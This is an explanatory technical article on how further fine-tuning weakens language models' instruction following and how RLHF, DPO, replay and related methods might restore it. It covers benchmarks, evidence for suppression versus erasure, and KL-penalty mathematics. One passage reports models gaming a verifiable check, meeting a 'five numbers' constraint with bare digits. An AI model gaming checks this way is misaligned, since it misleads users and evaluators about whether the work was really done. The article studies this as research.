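# Restoring instruction following after further fine-tuning: RLHF, DPO and SteerLM compared

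## What is instruction following, and how is its loss measured?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a prompt asks, including meeting its constraints on format, length and content. If a prompt asks for a three-sentence summary in French, the answer has to be a summary, be in French and stop after three sentences. Developers teach models this ability late in training, and further training can weaken it. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a chat assistant on medical questions and answers may get a model that answers medical questions better but no longer produces a bulleted list on request.

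The *original model* is the model before further fine-tuning, the *damaged model* is the model after it, and the *repaired model* is the result of trying to restore the lost ability to follow instructions.

### From pretraining to further fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two examples from early work with OpenAI's GPT. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced an English sentence in which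 the dog crossed the road.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good answers. SFT costs a small fraction of what pretraining does. If the instructions are varied enough, the model also gets better at tasks that were not among them, which is the goal of SFT.

The third stage, preference training, usually uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled to show which answer is better. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the prompt is a question about what malaria is, and the answer that explains the disease is labelled better than one that just admits ignorance. Raters only have to judge the answers, so they don't need to be able to write good ones themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation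 (DPO) both train on these labels, while SteerLM uses numerical quality scores.

Further fine-tuning is any additional training of a model that already follows instructions. Some developers train on images so that the model can answer questions about photographs. Others train on documents from a specialist domain, new facts, a new language, or long worked-out reasoning. The format of the data also varies. Domain documents are often plain text without instructions, used for more next-token prediction, while new facts tend to be written as short questions with short answers.

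Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) give an example of the damage in *InstructReplay*. They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on questions and answers from recent biomedical articles. Before that training, when asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the model wrote a 155-word letter in lowercase. Afterwards, it answered the same prompt with "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This reply is on topic, but it is not a letter and begins with a capital. The model's accuracy on IFEval, a test explained below, fell from 71% to 9%.

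### Four technical terms

**Log-probability.** At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its log-probability is the logarithm of that product, which equals the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 0.0625 and its natural logarithm is about −2.77. Longer answers have more negative terms in the sum, so researchers often divide it by the number of tokens, which gives about −0.92 in this example.

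**KL divergence.** This number measures how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's. For two models p and q at the same point in a text,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and p gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while q gives them 0.5 each: the divergence from p to q is about 0.37. Swapping the models gives about 0.51, so the order matters. Many training methods add a KL penalty to keep a model near a frozen copy, which researchers call the reference model.

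**Low-rank adapters (LoRA)** are small matrices added to a model and trained while its original weights stay frozen. Training them needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights.

**On-policy data** consists of answers sampled from the model being trained, rather than written by a person or another model. The distinction is partly one of degree, because answers sampled once before training become less representative of the model as its weights change.

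### Tests that a program can score

The standard test of this kind is IFEval. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced it, using 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas, or output in a given data format. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one or more such instructions. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and requires fewer than 487 words. The program checks the word limit, but not whether the name is right or whether the answer contains one at all.

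IFEval yields four scores. The prompt-level score counts a prompt as passed only if the answer meets every checkable instruction in it, while the instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. Both come in a strict and a loose version. Exact matching can fail a good answer, for instance when a model puts the required closing phrase in bold and the asterisks break the match. The loose version therefore checks eight variants of the answer, with and without the bold markers, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any variant passes. This can also let through a bad answer, such as one that meets a word limit only after its first line is removed.

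When comparing papers, it matters which of the four scores each one reports. In the original tests, GPT-4 scored 76.9% on the strictest version and 85.4% on the most lenient, and the gap for Google's smaller PaLM 2 S was 16 points. *VerIF* (2025) reports only the strict prompt-level score, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four.

A bigger weakness of IFEval is that developers have learned to train for it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, noted that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only two billion weights. They wrote IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 new types of constraint, on which GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% at the time. A developer who trains a damaged model on IFEval's 25 types of constraint could therefore restore its score but not its general ability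 to follow instructions.

Program-checked tests are also limited in coverage. Most centre on English (*MM-IFEval-Pro*, 2026), and IFEval contains few instructions that go against the habits a model learns in SFT, such as a request for advice without lists or paragraph breaks. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) collects 1,012 such questions in Chinese and English, and several models rank lower on them than on IFEval.

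### Tests that a model judges

Most requests have no condition that a short program can verify. For these, researchers ask a strong language model to act as judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model has to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. The base model LLaMA-13B scored 2.61, and Vicuna-13B, the same model fine-tuned on conversations, scored 6.39. In pairwise comparisons with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (81%).

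AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with a baseline model's instead of grading them one at a time. Both models answer the same 805 instructions, and for each instruction the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) selected 500 of them from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The judge first writes its own answer, then rates its preference between the model's answer and the baseline's on a five-point scale. Each pair is judged twice, with the order of the answers reversed, because judges tend to favour one position. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of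 very similar answers, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases when the order was swapped. A statistical model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate.

Some benchmarks separate models much better than others. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, Arena-Hard gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for 87.4% of pairs, and MT-Bench did so for 22.6%. A gain of 0.1 points on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a repair method works. Results are also harder to compare when the judges differ, because their win rates may not match. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses AlpacaEval with GPT-4o instead of the default judge.

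### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The best-documented problem with judges is that they prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the same GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. Arena-Hard makes a similar correction for length, headings, lists and bold type.

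Style can even affect a benchmark score more than accuracy does. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's Arena-Hard answers in several ways. Changing an important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

Further fine-tuning often shortens a model's answers, so a judge may mark the model down for brevity even when it has done everything the prompt asked. A repair that only makes the answers long again can also raise the judged score while the model still misses word limits and required formats.

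Program-checked tests have the opposite flaw, since an answer can satisfy every stated constraint and still be useless. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found such answers from recent frontier models. Three judge models gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request an average grade of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but received a grade of 2.00.

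Training can raise a model's score on one test of instruction following and lower it on another. When Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model for meeting constraints that a program could check, its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. Either result alone would have been misleading, so a study of restoring instruction following needs both kinds of test, ideally with constraints that were not in the repair data.

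Knowledge tests are no substitute for either. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, fell by an average of 0.4 points, while IFEval fell by 44.9. They scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to each option.

### Preventing, repairing and improving

The simplest way to measure a loss is to run the same test, with the same settings, on the original and the damaged model. A third run on the repaired model shows how much of the loss was recovered. If the scores are 80, 50 and 70, the loss is 30 points and the repair has recovered two thirds of it. This fraction is unreliable when the loss is small, because ordinary variation between runs can then change it greatly.

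These figures should be reported with a test of the new skill, because a model that learned nothing during fine-tuning would show no forgetting. In the experiments of Shi and colleagues, LoRA roughly halved the average decline on general benchmarks compared with standard fine-tuning, but it also cut the gain on the new questions from 15.2 points to 5.1.

Research on instruction following pursues three aims that are easy to confuse.

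Preventing the loss means changing the further fine-tuning itself, as InstructReplay does. The original model answers 9,600 general prompts before training starts, and a KL penalty then keeps the model close to its original probabilities on those answers while it learns the new facts. Across three models and two subject areas, scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 2.4 points with the penalty and 28.1 without it. The method helps only someone who controls the fine-tuning and has not yet done it.

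*Repairing* starts from a model that has already lost some of its ability to follow instructions. The developer may not have access to the earlier training data, and has to restore that ability without erasing the skill that the further fine-tuning was meant to add.

*Improving* means training an intact model to perform better than it ever has. *Life after DPO* (Lambert, 2024) describes a typical comparison, in which researchers take Tulu 2 13B straight after SFT, train it with DPO or PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF), and compare the results. Most published comparisons of preference methods are of this type.

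Their results may not carry over to repair. A penalty for moving away from the reference model protects abilities worth keeping when that model is intact. If the reference is the damaged model, the penalty also keeps the repaired model close to the behaviour the developer wants to undo.

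## Why does further fine-tuning weaken instruction following?

Further fine-tuning could erase the ability to follow instructions from a model's weights, or it could suppress that ability. In the second case, the model could still follow instructions but has learned to respond in other ways. A small set of examples can bring back a suppressed ability, but if the ability has been erased, the developer would have to repeat much of the original instruction training.

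A drop in a test score can mean that the model has lost knowledge or that the knowledge is only hidden. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy measured at a single moment in training is equally low in both cases. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, call the second case spurious forgetting. In their experiments on a synthetic dataset, the first few training steps on a new task were enough to disrupt how the model applied its knowledge to an old one. Telling the two cases apart requires other evidence, such as which scores fall and how quickly more training restores them.

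### What changes in a damaged model

The most detailed study is InstructReplay, in which Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini-instruct) on facts from two domains, recent biomedical articles and documents on energy and engineering. Each domain supplied 9,600 question-answer pairs. Training each model separately on each domain produced six damaged models. The table gives the average change over the six, with the smallest and largest change in brackets.

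| Test | Task | Change in points | Median answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | checkable instructions | −44.9 (−33.3 to −61.7) | 190 → 20 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard | reasoning puzzles | −36.0 (−15.6 to −70.0) | 122 → 54 words |
| HumanEval+ | writing code | −30.5 (−6.2 to −51.6) | 46 → 23 words |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | −28.0 (−5.0 to −45.0) | 242 → 42 words |
| MMLU | multiple-choice knowledge | −0.4 (+2.8 to −2.1) | no written answer |

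Of the five benchmarks, only MMLU does not require the model to write an answer. The model did much worse on the other four. Some of that loss was clearly due to the format of its answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers from which the scoring program could not extract a result rose from 6% to 45%.

The damaged models had taken on the style of their training data, in which answers averaged about 30 tokens. The original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. SmolLM3's one-sentence reply to the request for a lowercase letter fits this pattern.

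Little of the fall in IFEval comes from answers being too short to meet constraints such as a minimum word count. The pass rate on length constraints dropped only from 59.4% to 48.4%. It fell much further on required formats, such as lists or sections (89.8% to 35.2%), and on required opening or closing phrases (89.7% to 12.8%). On punctuation rules it fell only from 90.5% to 81.0%, presumably because a one-sentence answer rarely contains a forbidden comma.

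Shi and colleagues also pooled the answers of 60 models adapted by various methods, looking only at IFEval prompts that the original model had passed. The adapted models failed 20% of these prompts when their answers were close in length to the original model's, 70% when their answers were less than a quarter as long, and 49% when they were more than a quarter longer. Failure was therefore correlated with departing from the original model's way of answering, but a correlation across different methods cannot show that length itself causes failure.

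All this points towards suppression, but the evidence has one gap. MMLU and IFEval differ in what they test as well as in how they are scored. The steady MMLU score is good evidence that factual knowledge survived, but the ability to plan an answer around a constraint could have decayed without affecting that score.

### Testing the diagnosis by replay

If short factual answers pull the model's replies to users towards terseness, then a penalty against change should work best when it acts on replies to users. InstructReplay is a test of this prediction as well as a remedy. The original model's saved answers cover instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. Training on the new facts then minimises

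L = L_facts + 0.25 · L_replay.

L_facts is the ordinary SFT loss on the domain answers. L_replay is the average of KL(p₀‖p) over the tokens of the saved answers, where p₀ is the frozen original model and p is the model in training. At each position, the gradient of this penalty with respect to the model's raw output scores is p − p₀, so the penalty pushes p toward p₀ wherever the two models differ. The penalty is computed only on the saved texts and affects behavior on other texts only through the shared weights, so what it protects depends largely on which texts are saved.

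Shi and colleagues varied that choice while keeping the training schedule and the weight of 0.25 fixed. All figures below are averages over the six combinations of model and domain.

| What the training replayed | IFEval change | Average decline, five tests | Answer length on IFEval, relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −44.9 | 28.1 | 0.11 |
| Domain answers, with KL penalty | −43.3 | 20.6 | 0.19 |
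| Text the original model generated without any prompt, with KL penalty | −14.2 | 9.2 | 0.62 |
| General instructions with the dataset's answers, as SFT | −7.4 | 7.5 | 0.74 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers, as SFT | −4.0 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| General instructions with the model's own answers, with KL penalty (InstructReplay) | −2.6 | 2.4 | 0.85 |

The models learned the new facts about equally well in every row, with gains between 14.0 and 15.7 points, so the differences lie almost entirely in what they forgot. Penalising change on the domain answers hardly helped on IFEval. That comparison is a little unfair, since the domain answers had about a tenth as many tokens, but the unprompted text had as many tokens as InstructReplay and still left a much larger drop on IFEval. The choice of loss function mattered less. Plain SFT on the model's own answers did nearly as well as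 the KL penalty, and Shi and colleagues could not statistically separate the two in any of the six settings on their combined score for learning and forgetting.

With the same prompts and the same SFT loss, training on the dataset's answers caused more than twice as much forgetting as training on the model's own. On SmolLM3, the dataset's answers also lowered MMLU by 18.2 points in one domain and 12.3 in the other, far more than any other method did. About half of the dataset's academic answers began with an empty reasoning block, which the model learned to copy. Shi and colleagues removed those blocks and retrained, but MMLU did not recover, and they leave the cause open. General data added to help in a repair set can therefore do damage of its own.

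Every run began from the intact original model, so these results are about preventing damage rather than repairing it. A penalty that stops behaviour from changing would work equally well whether fine-tuning was going to suppress instruction following or erase it. The experiment therefore shows that the damage is in how the model replies to users, but not whether a developer could reverse it afterwards. The study was also small. All three models have about 3 to 4 billion weights, training lasted 300 steps, and the IFEval scores come from 120 of the 541 prompts.

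### Training data without format instructions

Training on images can push a model's style the other way. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) studied the LLaVA design, in which a vision encoder converts an image into input for a language model. The original LLaVA had followed text instructions less well than Vicuna, the language model inside it. Instead of Vicuna, Shiono and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a standard image dataset in which they found no explicit instructions about output format.

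The test asks the model to classify a text using only the labels defined in the prompt. For a film review, the labels may be "positive" and "negative" with their usual meanings, the same words with their meanings swapped, or meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". Swapped labels are the hardest because the instruction contradicts what the model has learned about the words. Answers are scored with F1, which combines recall (how much of the correct label appears in the answer) and precision (how much of the answer belongs to the label). If the correct output is "positive" and the model writes "The movie review is positive", recall is perfect but F1 is only 0.4.

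After training on LLaVA-Instruct-150K, both models scored lower than the original language models. In one example, the prompt allowed only one word, but the model trained on image descriptions answered with a full sentence. Similarly, a model trained on short facts wrote a sentence where the user wanted a letter. In both cases, the model carried over the style of its latest training data into prompts that asked for something else.

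To find out what in the data weakened instruction following, Shiono and colleagues had GPT-4 write two sets of 5,000 questions and answers about the same images. In one set, each question came with an instruction about the form of the answer, taken from IFEval. The other set had no such instructions. They also made text-only versions of both sets, with captions in place of the images. Models trained with the format instructions scored higher than models trained without them, whether or not the data included images, so the lack of format instructions seems to matter more than the images. All the models trained with format instructions still scored below the original language model, except Llama 2 trained on the text-only version.

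Mixing the 5,000 format examples into LLaVA-Instruct-150K, where they made up about 3% of the data, also raised the F1 score. On a judged benchmark of general image understanding, the Llama 2 model's score fell slightly, from 50.4 to 49.4, while the Llama 3.1 model's score rose from 45.4 to 49.0.

The recall figures are more direct evidence about suppression. Llama 3.1's recall was 66.9% without the format examples and 67.4% with them, so the right label was already present about as often, but with extra words around it. We would expect this if the model had kept the content and lost only the format. Llama 2's recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, which suggests that its training had harmed more than the format. The test is also narrow, as the paper acknowledges. It rewards one-word answers, so any data that made the model terser would raise its score, and the same terseness severely lowered IFEval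 scores in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. Adding format examples during training is a form of prevention, like InstructReplay.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis gives a more general reason to expect that a little training could undo the damage. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that later training mostly teaches it which format and style to use with people. Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after 1,000 examples had been enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions well. If the hypothesis is right, training on a few thousand short answers could suppress instruction following without erasing it, and a similar number of suitable examples could restore it.

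*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) examines what this layer contains. When the researchers added only the superficial part of an aligned model's knowledge to a base model, it stopped giving abrupt answers and began to work through problems in ordered steps. Most of the change was at the start of the answer, where an opening such as "To find" leads into a worked solution. This may help explain how light fine-tuning can do heavy damage, because changing the first few tokens can redirect the rest of the answer.

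Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the hypothesis a form that researchers can measure. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a target score δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P, given θ, ≥ δ }.

The program can contain compressed training examples, a small adapter or only a prompt. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the measured lengths are upper bounds. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, reaching the highest IFEval score obtained (68.5%) took about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes, whereas pretraining used terabytes of text. For the same model after post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, made almost no difference to the score. The post-training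 data included material for IFEval, which could explain part of that gap.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only intact models. If a damaged model lies between the pretrained and post-trained models, repairing it should take between a kilobyte and a few megabytes of information, which a modest dataset could provide.

Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving long after the first few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues agree but argue that the hypothesis has to be stated for a specific target score, since the last few points on a task may need far more information than the rest. The objection partly holds for instruction following. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, small subsets selected for quality improved knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset gave better IFEval scores than any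 of them. The paper's explanation is that instruction following depends on covering many kinds of instruction. A repair set can therefore probably be small, but a narrow one may restore compliance only with the constraints it contains.

### How quickly a suppressed skill returns

The most direct way to detect suppression is to retrain the damaged model briefly and see how fast the ability comes back. Sheikh (2026) did this in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, but for mathematical reasoning rather than instruction following. Instruction training was one of the causes of the damage there.

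Sheikh trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, and the other on 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then gave each copy twenty updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate. The copy trained on varied solutions kept its accuracy, while the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%. Twenty updates on puzzles with bare answers lowered the repeated-solutions copy to 22.5%. In these tests, Sheikh opened the model's reasoning section for it, so a failure to start reasoning does not explain the drops.

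Sheikh tried to restore the skill by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped early and letting it continue. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction training and 6.5% after the puzzles. By a criterion fixed in advance, this counted as evidence that the model had lost the competence, but later training results contradicted this. In the copy damaged by instruction training, a single update on new solutions raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates (160 examples) closed 98% of the gap to the other copy.

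Those 160 examples were mathematics and might have retaught the skill, so Sheikh also tried answers to ordinary chat prompts that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics. Twenty updates closed 98% of the gap after the instruction damage and 97% after the puzzles. Because these answers could hardly have taught mathematics, the model must still have had the skill. A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a skill has been erased.

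This may not carry over to instruction following, for two reasons. First, Sheikh trained only low-rank adapters, so the original skill remained in the base weights. Full fine-tuning does not guarantee that. Second, the base model could already reason well before this training. When Sheikh taught it a procedure that it could not carry out within the allowed length, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7, the same high-rate instruction training erased the new skill, however varied the examples had been. Instruction following falls somewhere between these cases, because a base model has the language and knowledge for it but learns to do it reliably only in post-training.

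### When suppression turns into erasure

Suppression may also be only the first stage of forgetting. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but for a long time they could still interpret text that used them, and their internal representations hardly changed. The representations decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

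The two stages depend differently on the learning rate η. After t steps, a consistent push moves the weights a distance proportional to ηt, while random noise in the updates partly cancels and moves them only by about η√t. Covering a given distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for a consistent push and 1/η² for noise. Luo and colleagues found the first pattern for the change in behaviour (suppression) and the second for the loss of representations (erasure). Tripling the learning rate therefore brings suppression in a third as many steps and erasure in a ninth as many. Pulling the weights back towards their original values delayed or prevented erasure, and strong weight decay, which pulls them towards zero, made it happen sooner.

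Luo and colleagues also trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, and its representations of French began to break down only after that. When the researchers put French back into the training data before the breakdown, the model recovered it at once. After the breakdown, it relearned French much less well. They also fine-tuned Qwen coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on particular formatting habits, and in only some cases did the model lose the behavior before its representations broke down. These step counts can't be converted into a safe limit for a larger chat model, but the order of events is a reason to repair early.

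For short fine-tuning runs, suppression is the better-supported explanation. Knowledge survives, the new style matches the new data, and a few updates reverse the loss in reasoning. There is also some direct evidence for instruction following, since a model trained on a company's internal documents regained most of its lost IFEval score after training on its own answers. The case for suppression is weakest after long training at a high learning rate with all weights updated, and for constraints that the original model had only just learned to meet. A developer can test a particular model by training it for a few updates on varied instructions and checking constraints that were not among them. A sharp rise in compliance would suggest suppression, while a slow rise would suggest that the model needs much more data.

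## How does RLHF work, and what does it need?

RLHF trains a language model to write answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts how human or AI raters would judge them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the work into three steps: training a model to follow instructions, fitting the reward model to preference labels, and optimising the language model against the reward model. When a developer uses RLHF to restore instruction following, the further fine-tuning has partly undone the first step.

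The best-documented early example of RLHF is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) gives its data sizes and settings.

### Collecting preference pairs

The developer gathers prompts like those users send and samples several answers to each, which raters then compare. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers yield 36. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Keeping every pair from a prompt in the same training batch prevented the overfitting.

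The labels are noisy, since the contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Jurafsky and Martin list preferences implicit in online material and judgments by language models as other sources of labels.

A repair also depends on which answers the raters see. If the damaged model replies to everything in one short sentence, both answers in a pair may break the same constraint, in which case the label gives no information about that constraint. Including some answers from the original model would give raters a compliant answer to choose.

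### Fitting the reward model

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

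If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 0.3 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 57%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Training minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), averaged over the pairs, where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l is the score of the other. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter.

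InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who labeled their training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other contractors 70% of the time. That is close to how often the contractors agreed with each other.

### Updating the language model with PPO

The raters' work is now finished, and the last stage needs only prompts. The language model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes the answer more likely if it scored better than expected. The objective is

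maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen reference model, and β sets the price of moving away from it. Without the KL term, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) shows, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Any error in the reward model could then decide what the language model writes.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the penalty applies to each token, while the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the answer. The penalty for each token is about β · (log π − log π_ref). If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the penalty is 1.39β.

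Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses another network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. The advantage A measures how much better the result was than that prediction. PPO also computes the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current weights and its probability when the model sampled it, then maximises

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

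The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so once a good token had become 20% more likely, raising its probability further did not improve the objective on that batch. Clipping limits how far the model moves in one update, while the KL penalty limits how far it gets from the reference model over the whole of training.

### The problem of a damaged reference model

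The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). The reference model is normally the model at the start of this stage, which in a repair is the damaged model.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one that follows the prompt's constraint and a terse one that ignores it, and the reward model scores the compliant answer 0.3 higher. The table shows how often the ideal trained model would comply.

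| Reference model | Compliance before | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 10% | 69% | 13% |
| Badly damaged | 1% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Original | 90% | 99% | 92% |

In the first row, the odds of compliance start at 1 to 9. At β = 0.1, training multiplies them by e³, or about 20, which gives 2.2 to 1. At β = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.35.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, give the general condition. The optimum favours the better answer only if

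log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] > −(r_w − r_l)/β.

Here the left side is log(1/9), or −2.2, so β has to be below about 0.14. Above that, even perfect training produces a model that is more likely to give the terse answer, because that is the best trade-off between reward and penalty.

A suitable β also depends on how strongly raters prefer compliant answers. With a reward gap of 0.3, they would choose the compliant answer only 57% of the time. If they chose it 90% of the time, the gap would be 2.2, and the damaged model would reach 50% compliance even at β = 1.

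Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied a similar problem in models trained to imitate larger ones, a process that tends to remove rare behaviours. They describe two obstacles. If a model almost never produces the wanted behaviour, there is almost nothing to reward. When the behaviour does appear, the penalty is large because the reference model gives it such a low probability. In their tests on the SmolLM2 family, preference training gave much lower rewards after imitation than before it.

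Cha and Cho's argument is strongest when the reference probability is close to zero, as it might be after erasure. If further fine-tuning has only suppressed instruction following, the gain in reward can outweigh the penalty. In the example, raising compliance from 10% to 90% requires a KL divergence of 1.76. At β = 0.02, the value for InstructGPT, the penalty is 0.035 and average reward rises by 0.24.

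### Using the original model as the reference

A developer who still has the original model could use it as the reference instead. The last row of the table suggests that the penalty would then pull the model towards compliance. It would also pull the model away from what the further fine-tuning taught it, because the original model gives low probability to the new facts. One option would be to use the original model as the reference on general prompts and the damaged model on domain prompts. For some kinds of fine-tuning, the original model cannot serve as the reference. A text-only model, for instance, cannot score answers to a question about an image.

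The direction of the KL divergence matters too. Shi and colleagues used KL(p₀‖p), which becomes very large if the trained model stops giving answers that the original model p₀ would give. RLHF uses the reverse, KL(π‖π_ref). *ARMOR* (2026) points out that this penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model but does not penalise dropping valid ones. In the two-answer example, the original model is terse 10% of the time. For a model that is always terse, the KL divergence is only 2.3 in the RLHF direction but infinite in the direction Shi and colleagues used. Using the original model as the reference therefore removes an obstacle to repair, but the reward still has to drive most of the repair.

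Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of anchoring to an older model in their work on InstructGPT. RLHF had lowered scores on reading-comprehension tests, and they tried to recover them in a 1.3-billion-parameter model by using GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. The penalty applied to answers to customers' prompts, which may be why it did little for reading comprehension. In Shi and colleagues' replay experiments, the penalty's effect also depended on which texts it covered.

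Another way to avoid relying on a poor reference is to replace it during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) periodically reset the reference to the current model. In theory, k rounds of resetting have the same optimum as one round with a penalty of β/k. At β = 1, the damaged model in the example would exceed 50% compliance in the eighth round. On a summarisation task, resets raised the win rate of a small Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1% but left that of a Qwen model at about 82%. On general instructions, they beat an ordinary KL penalty at only one of three model sizes. All these models were intact, so the experiments did not test whether resets help a damaged one.

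### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

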